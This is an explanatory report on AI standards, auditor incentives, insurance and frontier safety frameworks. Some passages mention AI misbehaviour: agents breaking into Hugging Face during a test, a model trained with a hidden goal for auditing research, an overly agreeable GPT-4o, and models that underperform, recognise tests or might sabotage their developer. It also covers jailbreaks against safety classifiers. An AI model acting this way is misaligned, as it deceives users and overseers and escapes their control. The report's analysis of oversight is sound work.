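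Work on that draft began in April 2024. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German public could comment on it from September to November 2026, and copies cost €173.40 or more. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public has a right to see harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission maintains that this right begins only when it cites a standard in the *Official Journal*, and therefore excludes drafts, minutes and the names of the experts' employers. On that reading, people can read the rules for free only once it is too late to change them. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request for more openness.

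Consumer groups and unions take part in setting standards with EU money. The consumer body ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation €366,000, but these sums must cover all their work on standards, from machinery to AI.

### NIST's work in the United States

NIST publishes its documents free and cannot make companies follow them. In February 2026 it began an initiative on standards for AI agents. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST will support industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. To save time, NIST also writes "zero drafts", early texts that standards committees can start from.

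In July, NIST announced a platform that grades models on data it keeps private (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Hiding the questions prevents developers from training a model to answer them, which is a common problem with published tests. A performance standard for AI would need tests of this kind.

Most of NIST's latest documents are preparation for future standards. They use "super intelligence", or SI, where NIST used to write AI. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May meeting of more than 400 people. It identifies sharing incident information and dividing responsibility between developers and deployers as areas for future work. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft list of attacks on AI agents and defences against them, meant to give later standards a common vocabulary.

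### The gap at the frontier

None of the four AI standards limits the capabilities of the most powerful models. AIUC-1 is mainly for companies that build or use agents and has no controls for the developers of the underlying models. ISO 42001 and NIST's framework can apply to those developers, but neither sets a level of danger at which a company must stop.

The European Commission had not yet asked for standards on general-purpose models by October 2026. It points developers to the voluntary code of practice instead, but European Parliament Research notes that only a harmonised standard carries the legal presumption of conformity.

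The closest thing to a standard for dangerous capabilities is a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives its users. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for public comments on the draft. Researchers typically measure uplift by giving two groups the same task and letting only one group use the model. To measure uplift for biological weapons, they use harmless tasks that need similar skills.

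Such studies are difficult to interpret. Suppose 30 of 100 people with the model succeed, against 20 of 100 with only a search engine. The apparent uplift is 10 percentage points, but with groups this small, the true figure could plausibly be from −2 to 22. The result also depends on the volunteers' skill, how much time they have and whether testers switch off the model's safeguards. Two developers could test equally dangerous models and report very different results, so a common method would be valuable.

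A common method still wouldn't settle how much uplift is too much, which safeguards a developer must then have, or how it should prove that they work. For now, each developer sets its own limit. UL could judge fire hazards from past fires, and insurers had plenty of evidence about those. For a model that might help someone start a pandemic, a committee would have to agree on a limit before the first accident, and much of the expertise would come from the developers of such models.

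## Who audits AI companies and who pays the auditor

A standard changes little unless somebody checks whether companies follow it. AI companies usually choose and pay their auditors, so a strict auditor may lose its customer. An auditor can also judge only what the company lets it see.

### What the auditor gets to see

| What the auditor examines | What this can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
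| Documents, such as policies and test records | Whether the company has rules and records of following them | Failures that nobody wrote down |
| The running system | How the system responds to the auditor's questions and attacks | Behaviour the auditor didn't think to test |
| The model's internals and training data | Tendencies that don't appear in ordinary use | Anything that current methods can't interpret |
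| Staff | Whether people work as the documents describe | Problems that staff don't know about or are afraid to mention |

The online lender's agent can change repayment dates. An auditor can conclude from the lender's policies only that employees are supposed to approve each change. The auditor needs the agent's logs to find out whether they do, and has to attack the agent to find out whether a customer could bypass their approval.

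In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could study the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and all three found the goal. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it. Four teams are too few to measure the effect of access, and the training data contained strong clues, but an auditor who can only talk to a model should be cautious about claiming to have ruled out a problem.

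Anthropic has since proposed a rule on access, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Outside evaluators would see the developer's unredacted risk report, use its most capable models and receive reasonable answers to their questions. They could publish their criticisms but not trade secrets. Access to the most capable models matters because developers may use a model internally long before they release it.

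Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary and reports on whether the developer substantially complied with the law, which requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks. A developer with an undemanding framework could therefore pass.

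Even an auditor with full access may not have a good test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intend, and that experts don't agree on which risks matter most.

### Why certificates go out of date

A certificate describes a system as it was when the auditor tested it. If a developer updates its model every six weeks, an annual audit covers about one version in nine. Quarterly testing is better but can still miss a lot. It would probably have missed the overly agreeable version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew after about a week.

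The system can also change without a new model. For example, the lender could give its agent access to customers' bank accounts, which would make every earlier security test less relevant. Connecticut's new pilot programme for verifying AI models requires verifiers to have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change to its training data, the setting in which people use it, or its purpose. Verifiers still have to learn about the change, and usually only the company can tell them.

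### Paying for an opinion

An auditor can lose business by reporting faults if its customer can replace it. Suppose an audit firm earns $200,000 a year from a developer and discovers a fault serious enough for the developer to lose its certificate. If the firm reports the fault, the developer may hire a competitor next year, whereas a firm that says nothing keeps the income and suffers only if somebody later finds out.

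The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which risk their reputations when they approve a company's accounts. One such firm, Arthur Andersen, collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts. Fear of a similar collapse probably keeps auditors more honest, but Arthur Andersen collapsed only after Enron's investors had lost their money.

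An AI auditor may depend on the company it audits for more than its fee. The research organisation METR investigated after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. METR also did its analysis with a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. This dependence doesn't make METR's findings wrong, but few non-profit organisations could afford such an investigation without the company's help.

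### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on paying auditors comes from the western Indian state of Gujarat, which requires many of its more polluting plants to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues) tested a different way of hiring these auditors.

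The two-year trial covered 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes. The researchers randomly selected 233 plants for the new system and left the other 240 to choose and pay their auditors as before. Under the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and, in the second year, added a bonus for accuracy. Independent teams repeated the measurements at some plants.

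Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit on particles in their smoke, but independent measurements put the figure at 59 per cent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully on the plants assigned to them under the new one, so the difference did not come from hiring better auditors.

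The plants responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. If emissions followed a bell curve, this would move a typical plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. This modest improvement came from changing the auditors' incentives without tightening the pollution limits.

The trial can't show which change mattered most, because the new system introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. It also depended on a regulator that could close a plant, so honest reports had consequences. Pollution is also easier to audit than AI, because a second team can check a reading by putting a probe in the same chimney. Two competent teams may attack the same AI model and honestly reach different conclusions.

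### The implants that passed inspection

An auditor can also fail by looking in the wrong place. In the European Union, makers of medical devices choose and pay private certifiers. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, to certify its breast implants. PIP had approval to use medical-grade silicone gel but filled many implants with cheaper industrial silicone. French government inspectors discovered this in March 2010, after an unusual number of implants had ruptured. By then, at least about 300,000 women had received PIP implants.

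TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2006, always with advance notice, and PIP's employees hid the industrial silicone before inspectors arrived. The certifier never examined the company's business records or tested an implant. A German patient who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud.

In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, read business records or test devices, although they had to act on evidence of a problem. French and German courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable to the women. EU rules now require a surprise visit at least once every five years.

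PIP deceived its certifier, so the case doesn't prove that TÜV Rheinland was lenient to keep a customer. But a certifier that demanded invoices and arrived unannounced would have been more trouble for manufacturers than its competitors were. An AI developer could similarly mislead an auditor by providing a model with stricter filters than the version it sells. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, even if nobody at the company intended this.

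### Licensed verifiers

One remedy is to let companies keep choosing their auditors, but only from those the government has licensed. Supporters call these auditors independent verification organisations, or IVOs. The idea builds on Hadfield's proposal for competing private regulators. Fathom, the non-profit behind model legislation on the subject, sponsored California's law.

| | Connecticut | Ohio | California |
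|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law since May 2026, with a pilot from July 2027 to June 2030 | Bill, with three committee hearings in March 2026 | Law since September 2026, with criteria due by January 2028 |
| Who approves verifiers | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five | Attorney general | Government Operations Agency |
| What a company gains in a lawsuit | It can use its verification as evidence | The court presumes that it is not liable | The court treats an audit as relevant but not conclusive |

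None of the three requires an AI company to use a verifier, so the legal benefit is an important reason to use one. Suppose an app recommends the wrong dose of a medicine and a patient is badly hurt, but the app's developer has a valid verification that covers this risk.

In Connecticut, the developer could show the verification to the court as evidence that it had taken care. It would lose that right if it had behaved recklessly, materially misled the verifier or ignored a correction the verifier required, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026). The verification would not affect a case brought by the state. BABL AI, an audit firm, reports that the governor signed the bill on 14 May.

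Ohio's bill would help the developer much more. *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (Maisva, 2026) explains that the patient would need clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct or a breach of the developer's obligations to the verifier, and would also have to prove that this conduct caused the injury. Ordinary carelessness would not be enough. If the verifier used a poor test and the developer did everything the verifier asked, the patient would probably lose.

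California's law is closer to Connecticut's. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) allows a verifier to accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out the most direct form of bribery but doesn't solve the $200,000 problem, because an auditor with a fixed fee still wants to be hired again. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a companion law creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from doing the audits the law covers.

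Connecticut and Ohio would also let verifiers propose their own definition of acceptable risk. The state would have to approve it, but officials who lack the expertise to set a limit may struggle to recognise one that is too lax.

### The dispute over choosing the referee

In a July 2026 article for AI Frontiers, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that competition between verifiers would reward leniency. Banks that sold mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis could choose among credit-rating agencies, which put pressure on the agencies to give good ratings. AI developers would have the same choice, and much more at stake than an audit fee. If a strict verifier would delay a product by four weeks and each week is worth $5 million, choosing a lenient one would save the developer $20 million.

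He thinks legal protection makes this worse because it gives developers a reason to do whatever earns the protection instead of whatever reduces risk most cheaply. This objection applies strongly to Ohio's presumption and less to California's law, which treats an audit only as evidence.

Supporters reply that a verifier can lose its licence for grading too easily. Under Ohio's bill, the attorney general would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified caused a material harm of the kind the verifier was licensed to prevent, although the verifier might get a chance to fix the problem first. The bill also requires verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry. Connecticut could withdraw its approval of a verifier if a harm revealed a material weakness in the verifier's methods.

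Weil answers that a government would need technical knowledge to detect lenient verifiers, and that it would be using verifiers because it lacked that knowledge. He is right that revoking licences after accidents is weak protection against rare disasters. But the government may not need as much expertise as he suggests. In Gujarat, independent teams caught false readings by repeating a sample of the measurements. A government could similarly repeat a sample of a verifier's tests, though this would work better for counting a chatbot's errors than for judging whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

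CSIS adds that licensed verifiers could show insurers whether their customers have safeguards in place, so the two approaches could support each other. Greg Allen, who wrote the paper, testified for Ohio's bill alongside Hadfield, Fathom and the state's Chamber of Commerce, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628*.

Nobody yet knows whether there will be enough qualified auditors. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups described the supply of AI auditing as "virtually non-existent" when they opposed the auditor register. They had an interest in delaying the register, but the shortage is real. If there were only a handful of audit firms, a state might also hesitate to revoke the licence of one that many developers depended on.

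Paying auditors from a central fund would address the conflict of interest more directly. Anthropic's proposal mentions government money or a common fund to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer. If five developers each contributed $10 million a year, a public body could use the $50 million to hire auditors and assign them at random. This arrangement would resemble the Gujarat system, but none of the three state schemes requires it.

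### Insurers as paymasters

Weil would make developers buy liability insurance and let the insurers check them. An insurer could hire the same specialists that a licensed verifier would hire, but the insurer would lose money if those specialists approved a dangerous product.

Suppose an insurer offers $25 million of cover. A careful developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of claiming the full amount, and a careless one has a 4 per cent chance. If a false certificate leads the insurer to charge the careless developer the careful one's premium, the insurer loses an average of $750,000 a year. It therefore has good reason to pay for an honest test and to stop using an auditor if the developers it certifies keep making claims.

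Underwriters Laboratories answered to insurers in its early decades, but manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks this arrangement still works for toasters because a faulty toaster usually endangers the person who bought it. Those harmed by a frontier AI model are more likely to be third parties, such as a company whose network a rogue agent attacks.

Insurers have no financial incentive to account for losses above the policy limit, so Weil accepts that they would be no better than paid auditors at judging extreme risks. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones and keep public oversight of the dangers that premiums don't reflect.

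Insurers can also decide that checking customers isn't worth the cost, as cyber insurers did for years. Making insurance compulsory would bring insurers more business, but they would still be tempted to compete by asking fewer questions.

### Government testing

Government testers don't depend on developers for future business. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, alongside developers' own tests and outside assessments. Governments also have sensitive data that can help with the most dangerous tests. A private auditor may not know enough about weapons to judge whether a model's answer would help somebody build one.

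Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared auditing AI companies to the work of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve new aircraft in the United States. He wants qualified third parties to test powerful models and the authorities to be able to block or reverse a release. But the FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft best. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

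Government AI agencies would face the same shortage of knowledge, and developers can pay experts more than agencies can. An agency might also go easy on a company the government considers important to national security. Government testing is probably most useful for a few very powerful models, which could cause more harm than any insurance policy would cover. It is much less practical for checking every lender's chatbot.

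### From a certificate to an insurance policy

ElevenLabs' voice agents show how private certification and insurance can already work together. ElevenLabs needed the AIUC-1 certificate to insure the agents, and outside testers repeat the evaluations every quarter. If the agents begin to fail, ElevenLabs could lose the certificate and then the insurance, which gives it a reason to fix them.

The certificate is more useful to a customer whose agent resembles the one tested. Businesses write their own instructions for ElevenLabs' agents and can choose among several companies' language models to run them. A clinic's agent may therefore behave differently from the one that passed.

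Several parties could benefit from a lenient audit. ElevenLabs wants to sell its agents, and a manager who has already decided to buy them may want a certificate mainly to satisfy the legal department. The testers want more work, so they have more reason to be strict if the insurer can replace them than if ElevenLabs can.

AIUC's position is the most complicated because it both writes the standard and sells the insurance. An easier test could bring it more customers for both. How much it would lose from a bad certificate depends on who pays the claims. Suppose a firm earns a 15 per cent commission on a policy with a $200,000 annual premium, or $30,000 a year. If other insurers pay all the claims, the firm loses nothing directly when the product fails. If it had to pay a tenth of a $50 million claim, it would lose $5 million and have a much stronger reason to keep the test rigorous.

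The insurers that pay the claims have the most to lose, but they may not discover for years that a certificate was too lenient. If a careless customer has a 1 per cent chance of a large claim each year, the chance of no large claim in ten years is about 90 per cent. If an insurer has 50 such customers and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one large claim is about 40 per cent each year. An insurer with many customers will therefore notice poor certification sooner, unless it has so few claims that it can dismiss each one as bad luck.

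## How an AI laboratory's safety framework works

Under a frontier safety framework, the developer names an ability that could cause a catastrophe, describes the level at which it would be too dangerous without safeguards, and tests its models for it. If a model reaches that level, the developer adds safeguards, decides whether to release the model and publishes its reasons.

### Biological weapons in Anthropic's framework

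Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was at version 3.4 in December 2026. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a catastrophic weapon and use it. The second covers new weapons that could do at least as much damage as Covid-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds.

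Both thresholds are described in words, without test scores. Anthropic used to specify its tests in advance but stopped in October 2024, partly because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Its staff now have to judge what a set of results means. Suppose a model scores 80 per cent in a virology exam on which human experts average 50 per cent. A person with the right answers may still fail at the laboratory bench, so staff have to decide whether the model's answers count as significant help.

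Testers try to get the best performance they can from a model, as a determined attacker would. They often use a version that developers have trained not to refuse requests, since a refusal would hide what the model can do.

A laboratory can apply safeguards without test results that prove a model is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the known-weapons threshold, so it applied the matching safeguards. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) now treats its most powerful models as having the known-weapons ability. In February 2026 it was watching for the new-weapons ability, which it thought might arrive within months.

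Anthropic calls the safeguards ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. They include classifiers, separate AI models that read questions and answers and block those that could help with weapons. Vetted users, such as vaccine researchers, can get exemptions. Anthropic (2026) describes a plan with four layers: control over who gets access, instant filtering, slower checks of finished answers, and rapid repairs when somebody finds a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards).

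Layers of safeguards help most if they fail for different reasons. Suppose an attacker has to get past three layers that each stop 90 per cent of attempts. One attempt in 1,000 succeeds if the layers fail independently, but one in ten succeeds if any trick that gets past one layer gets past them all. Anthropic therefore pays outsiders a bounty for finding jailbreaks.

In 2026 Anthropic compared these bounty hunters with an automated attacker, using the same eight questions and three generations of biological weapons classifiers. Its *Previous goals* (2026) reports that the automated system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and tied in the other. The system needed one or two days, while the people had weeks or months. Anthropic can now find weaknesses sooner, but the result also suggests that the bounty hunters had been missing some, and that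 an attacker with similar software might find them too.

Internal experts then write up the evidence in a Risk Report, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can appoint directors, only after deciding. But the board and the trust must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose.

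Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it releases a much more capable model in between, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. It may remove sensitive passages from the public version, but it must disclose each removal and show the full text to at least 200 employees.

Outside review is required only if redactions have removed important information from a report and the report covers a model that has crossed a different threshold, the one for automating AI research. A model that could help create a new biological weapon would not trigger a review by itself, although the trust can ask for one at any time.

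### Binding conditions and stated goals

A binding condition is a requirement, such as having a safeguard ready, that a company must meet before it releases a model. A stated goal is a result the company hopes to achieve by some date, but it can still release models if it fails. Anthropic's 2023 policy consisted mainly of binding conditions. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated the measures it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from stricter ones it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to adopt alone.

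Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for known weapons, so its commitments differ little from them. The difference is large for new weapons. Anthropic recommends that developers secure their models against even well-resourced attackers, which would probably require about level 4 on RAND's five-level security scale. That level should withstand the routine operations of the leading state hacking agencies. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers about the most likely threats. It could therefore follow its policy exactly and still release a model with weaker security than it recommends for all developers.

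Anthropic's framework still provides for delay in two cases. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors with a model that can automate AI research, it will wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make this argument, it will match their safeguards or wait until it can. Anthropic concedes that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether either case applies. Neither case covers a model whose only dangerous ability is biological.

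The Roadmap, by contrast, consists of goals. On 19 October 2026 it had five dated goals, from a policy proposal due on 15 December to a broad improvement in security due by July 2027. Anthropic had finished its automated attacker almost three months early, and had postponed a deadline for studying isolated computer networks from May to September so that staff could work on other security improvements. No release depended on any of these dates. Anthropic had also retired a goal on checking that Claude follows its published principles, and admitted that it had tested its own arguments less extensively than planned.

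The research organisation GovAI defends this candour in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, arguing that honesty about a company's constraints is better than commitments it won't keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi objects that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on, and identifies flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. A dated goal gives employees and critics something definite to ask about, but it doesn't give them the power to stop a release.

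How firmly a condition binds a company depends on the company's procedure for changing it. Anthropic's board can approve a new version of its safety framework after consulting the trust, and the company does not have to publish the text until the day it takes effect.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compared

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) follow much the same procedure. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026. The table describes version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025.

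| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Biological thresholds | Known weapons, for people with basic training; new weapons, for well-funded teams | "High": helps novices make known weapons. "Critical": helps experts create a new threat, or completes the whole process without people | "Critical": helps people with low to medium resources do severe harm. "Tracked": the same, for significant but not severe harm |
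| Safeguards | ASL-3, over more uses once a model crosses the new-weapons threshold | At High, before release; at Critical, during development too | At both levels, measures that reduce the risk to an acceptable level; at Critical, also a written safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees them | "The appropriate governance function" |
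| Outside review | Compulsory in one narrow case or if the trust asks | If the company thinks it necessary and feasible | If the company thinks it appropriate |
| Grounds for an exception | Risk from rivals' models, with approval from the board and the trust | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Rivals' models are as capable and less protected, or the company judges its security adequate anyway |

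Google DeepMind is the least clear about who is responsible. Its section on governance is one paragraph and names no person or committee. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls that section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement. But the framework has a useful feature, an alert threshold that the company sets slightly before each critical level. If a model reaches it, staff have to consider whether a later version could become dangerous before the next full assessment.

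None of the three companies specifies the most important quantity, which is how safe is safe enough. A safety case is a written argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, but Google DeepMind doesn't say whether "acceptable" means a one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly objects that OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work. Anthropic asks for a "strong argument", which is no more precise.

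Reaching the highest threshold in OpenAI's framework, Critical, makes a model harder to release but doesn't forbid its release, as the Astra model shows. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had a Critical ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. Its *Path to Astra* explains that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI then released the model with stronger safeguards.

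The exceptions for rivals' behaviour could weaken all three frameworks at once. Suppose a group has a 1 per cent chance of carrying out an attack without AI, and a rival's public model raises it to 2 per cent. A new model that raises it to 2.5 per cent adds 1.5 percentage points compared with a world without AI, but only half a point compared with the rival's model. Google DeepMind defines its threshold by the larger figure but may consider the smaller one when deciding whether to release a model. After five more releases that each added half a point, the chance would be 5 per cent, even though each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small.

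The companies have some protection against this. Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as risky. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI's exception drew attention when it appeared. But OpenAI has promised to announce any use of the exception and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. A developer with no such exception, however, might withdraw a fairly safe model and leave its customers with a more dangerous one.

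### Other safety practices

Developers publish model reports, often called system cards, with major releases. The reports describe the tests and safeguards so that outside researchers can spot weak evidence. A report can only expose problems in what the company chose to test and disclose.

Red teams look for failures that ordinary tests miss. Employees know the system best, while outsiders bring knowledge and languages that the company may lack. Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers who spoke 45 languages between them, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

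Staged release, in which a developer starts with a few users and adds more, can reveal rare faults. If a fault appears in one of every 100,000 conversations, testers who hold 10,000 conversations have about a 90 per cent chance of missing it, but a limited release with a million conversations would produce about ten cases. This is a poor way to discover that a model helps people make biological weapons, because a single case could be a disaster. For that risk, starting small helps because the company can choose users it trusts.

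Some failures happen before a model is released. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes controls for each stage: isolated environments during research, close monitoring when employees use a model, and protection against misuse once the public has it. Such controls can be expensive. Constantin estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing a task needs, or $200,000 for a task that would otherwise use $1 million of computing.

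Someone who stole a model's weights could remove its safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic planned to require more than one person's approval for access to the weights, make access temporary, and plant fake weights that would reveal an intruder. Google DeepMind recommends security against insiders and well-resourced criminals for models at its critical biological level. It is less concerned about state hackers at that level, because the people who would gain most from the model's help are unlikely to be capable of such a theft.

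Internal audits and safety boards can catch managers who skip a step. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside reviewer to check whether it followed its procedures, but the reviewer does not assess whether the resulting decisions were safe. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend against a release, but the company's leaders can overrule it.

Employees may know about a breach that no document records. Anthropic's staff can report one anonymously and choose a recipient outside the Responsible Scaling Officer's chain of command. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises that it will not retaliate and will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. The company investigates the reports itself, and these protections are useful only if employees trust them.

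A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on others, so developers gain from sharing what they find. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Nuclear plant operators share information in a similar way through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, but the Forum, unlike the Institute, doesn't inspect or grade its members.

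### How one laboratory's practice spreads

GovAI counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published the first. Google DeepMind cites Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies among the work that informed its own. Governments added pressure in May 2024, when 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish such frameworks.

Companies copied some parts more readily than others. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared earlier versions of 12 frameworks. All 12 had a policy on updating the framework, but only eight gave conditions for halting development, and seven discussed how to draw out a model's full abilities during tests.

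Staff also carry ideas between companies. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, joined Anthropic in 2024. A particular rule is hard to trace to any one person's move, since the companies also read each other's publications.

Customers can spread a practice by asking every supplier for it, as Microsoft does with certificates, but they can also resist one. Many of Anthropic's customers want a guarantee that it will not keep their data, while its safety staff need records to detect misuse. Anthropic says that offering this guarantee to everyone would greatly hamper that work.

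Practices spread furthest once they are written into law. According to GovAI, the voluntary frameworks provided a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. Companies then changed their documents in response to those rules. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets the Californian and European requirements. It includes harmful manipulation, a risk that the European code covers but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does not track.

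A company without a framework can now start from a free template by METR (2025), which draws mainly on the European code. METR warns that it doesn't consider the template state of the art or sufficient to reduce risks to acceptable levels. A developer could fill it in and satisfy a customer without making its models much safer. Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks also encourage developers to make vague promises, which carry less legal risk.

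GovAI also worries that imitation could work in reverse, with other companies using Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as an excuse to loosen their own commitments.

### What capability tests can miss

Every threshold depends on tests, which were most reliable when models were weak. A model that failed a basic biology quiz could give an attacker little help. Once models pass the quiz, the score no longer shows whether they are dangerous, and testers need slower and less certain methods, such as uplift studies.

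A test can also understate what a model can do. In 2024 Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has about a 65 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten. A tester who allows only one attempt would badly underestimate the model's usefulness to somebody who can recognise the right answer. This underestimate matters more for cyberattacks, where an attacker can quickly check whether the code works, than for biology, where checking may take weeks and require skills the attacker lacks.

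People also find new uses for a model after its release. Google DeepMind tries to allow for this by testing models with tools that users are likely to add, and it sets alert thresholds that leave a margin for progress between assessments. But nobody knows how wide the margin should be. Anthropic once planned for a sixfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that combines hardware with better methods, then conceded that it could not use its techniques to predict confidently whether a model would stay below a threshold over that range.

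A model that recognises a test might underperform, which would hide a dangerous ability, or act more cautiously than it would in real use, which would hide a dangerous tendency. Anthropic accepts that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, and it wants outside reviewers who understand how test results can mislead.

In February 2026 the company reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. Relying on subjective judgement gives the people who decide more room to reach the answer that suits the company.

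A developer can avoid some of these problems by assuming that a model has the dangerous ability, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. The developer's safety case then depends on the safeguards, which are easier to test than the ability. Testers can try thousands of ways to get past a biological weapons classifier and count how many work. However, the filters sometimes block legitimate research, and assuming the ability helps much less if the danger is that the model might sabotage its developer's work. Part of the evidence that it won't do so has to come from how it behaves in tests, and that evidence could be worthless if the model recognises the tests.

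## Whether AI laboratories keep their voluntary commitments

AI laboratories have kept many of their voluntary commitments, especially those that were easy to keep. Their record is weaker on promises that could delay a product. Outsiders often can't tell whether laboratories have kept some of the most important promises, such as protecting models from theft, because the companies keep the evidence secret.

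### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed on in 2024. The commitments included letting outsiders attack the companies' models in tests, protecting model weights, and reporting what the models could and couldn't do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what all 16 companies had done.

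The study divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI led with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only about five months before the cut-off.

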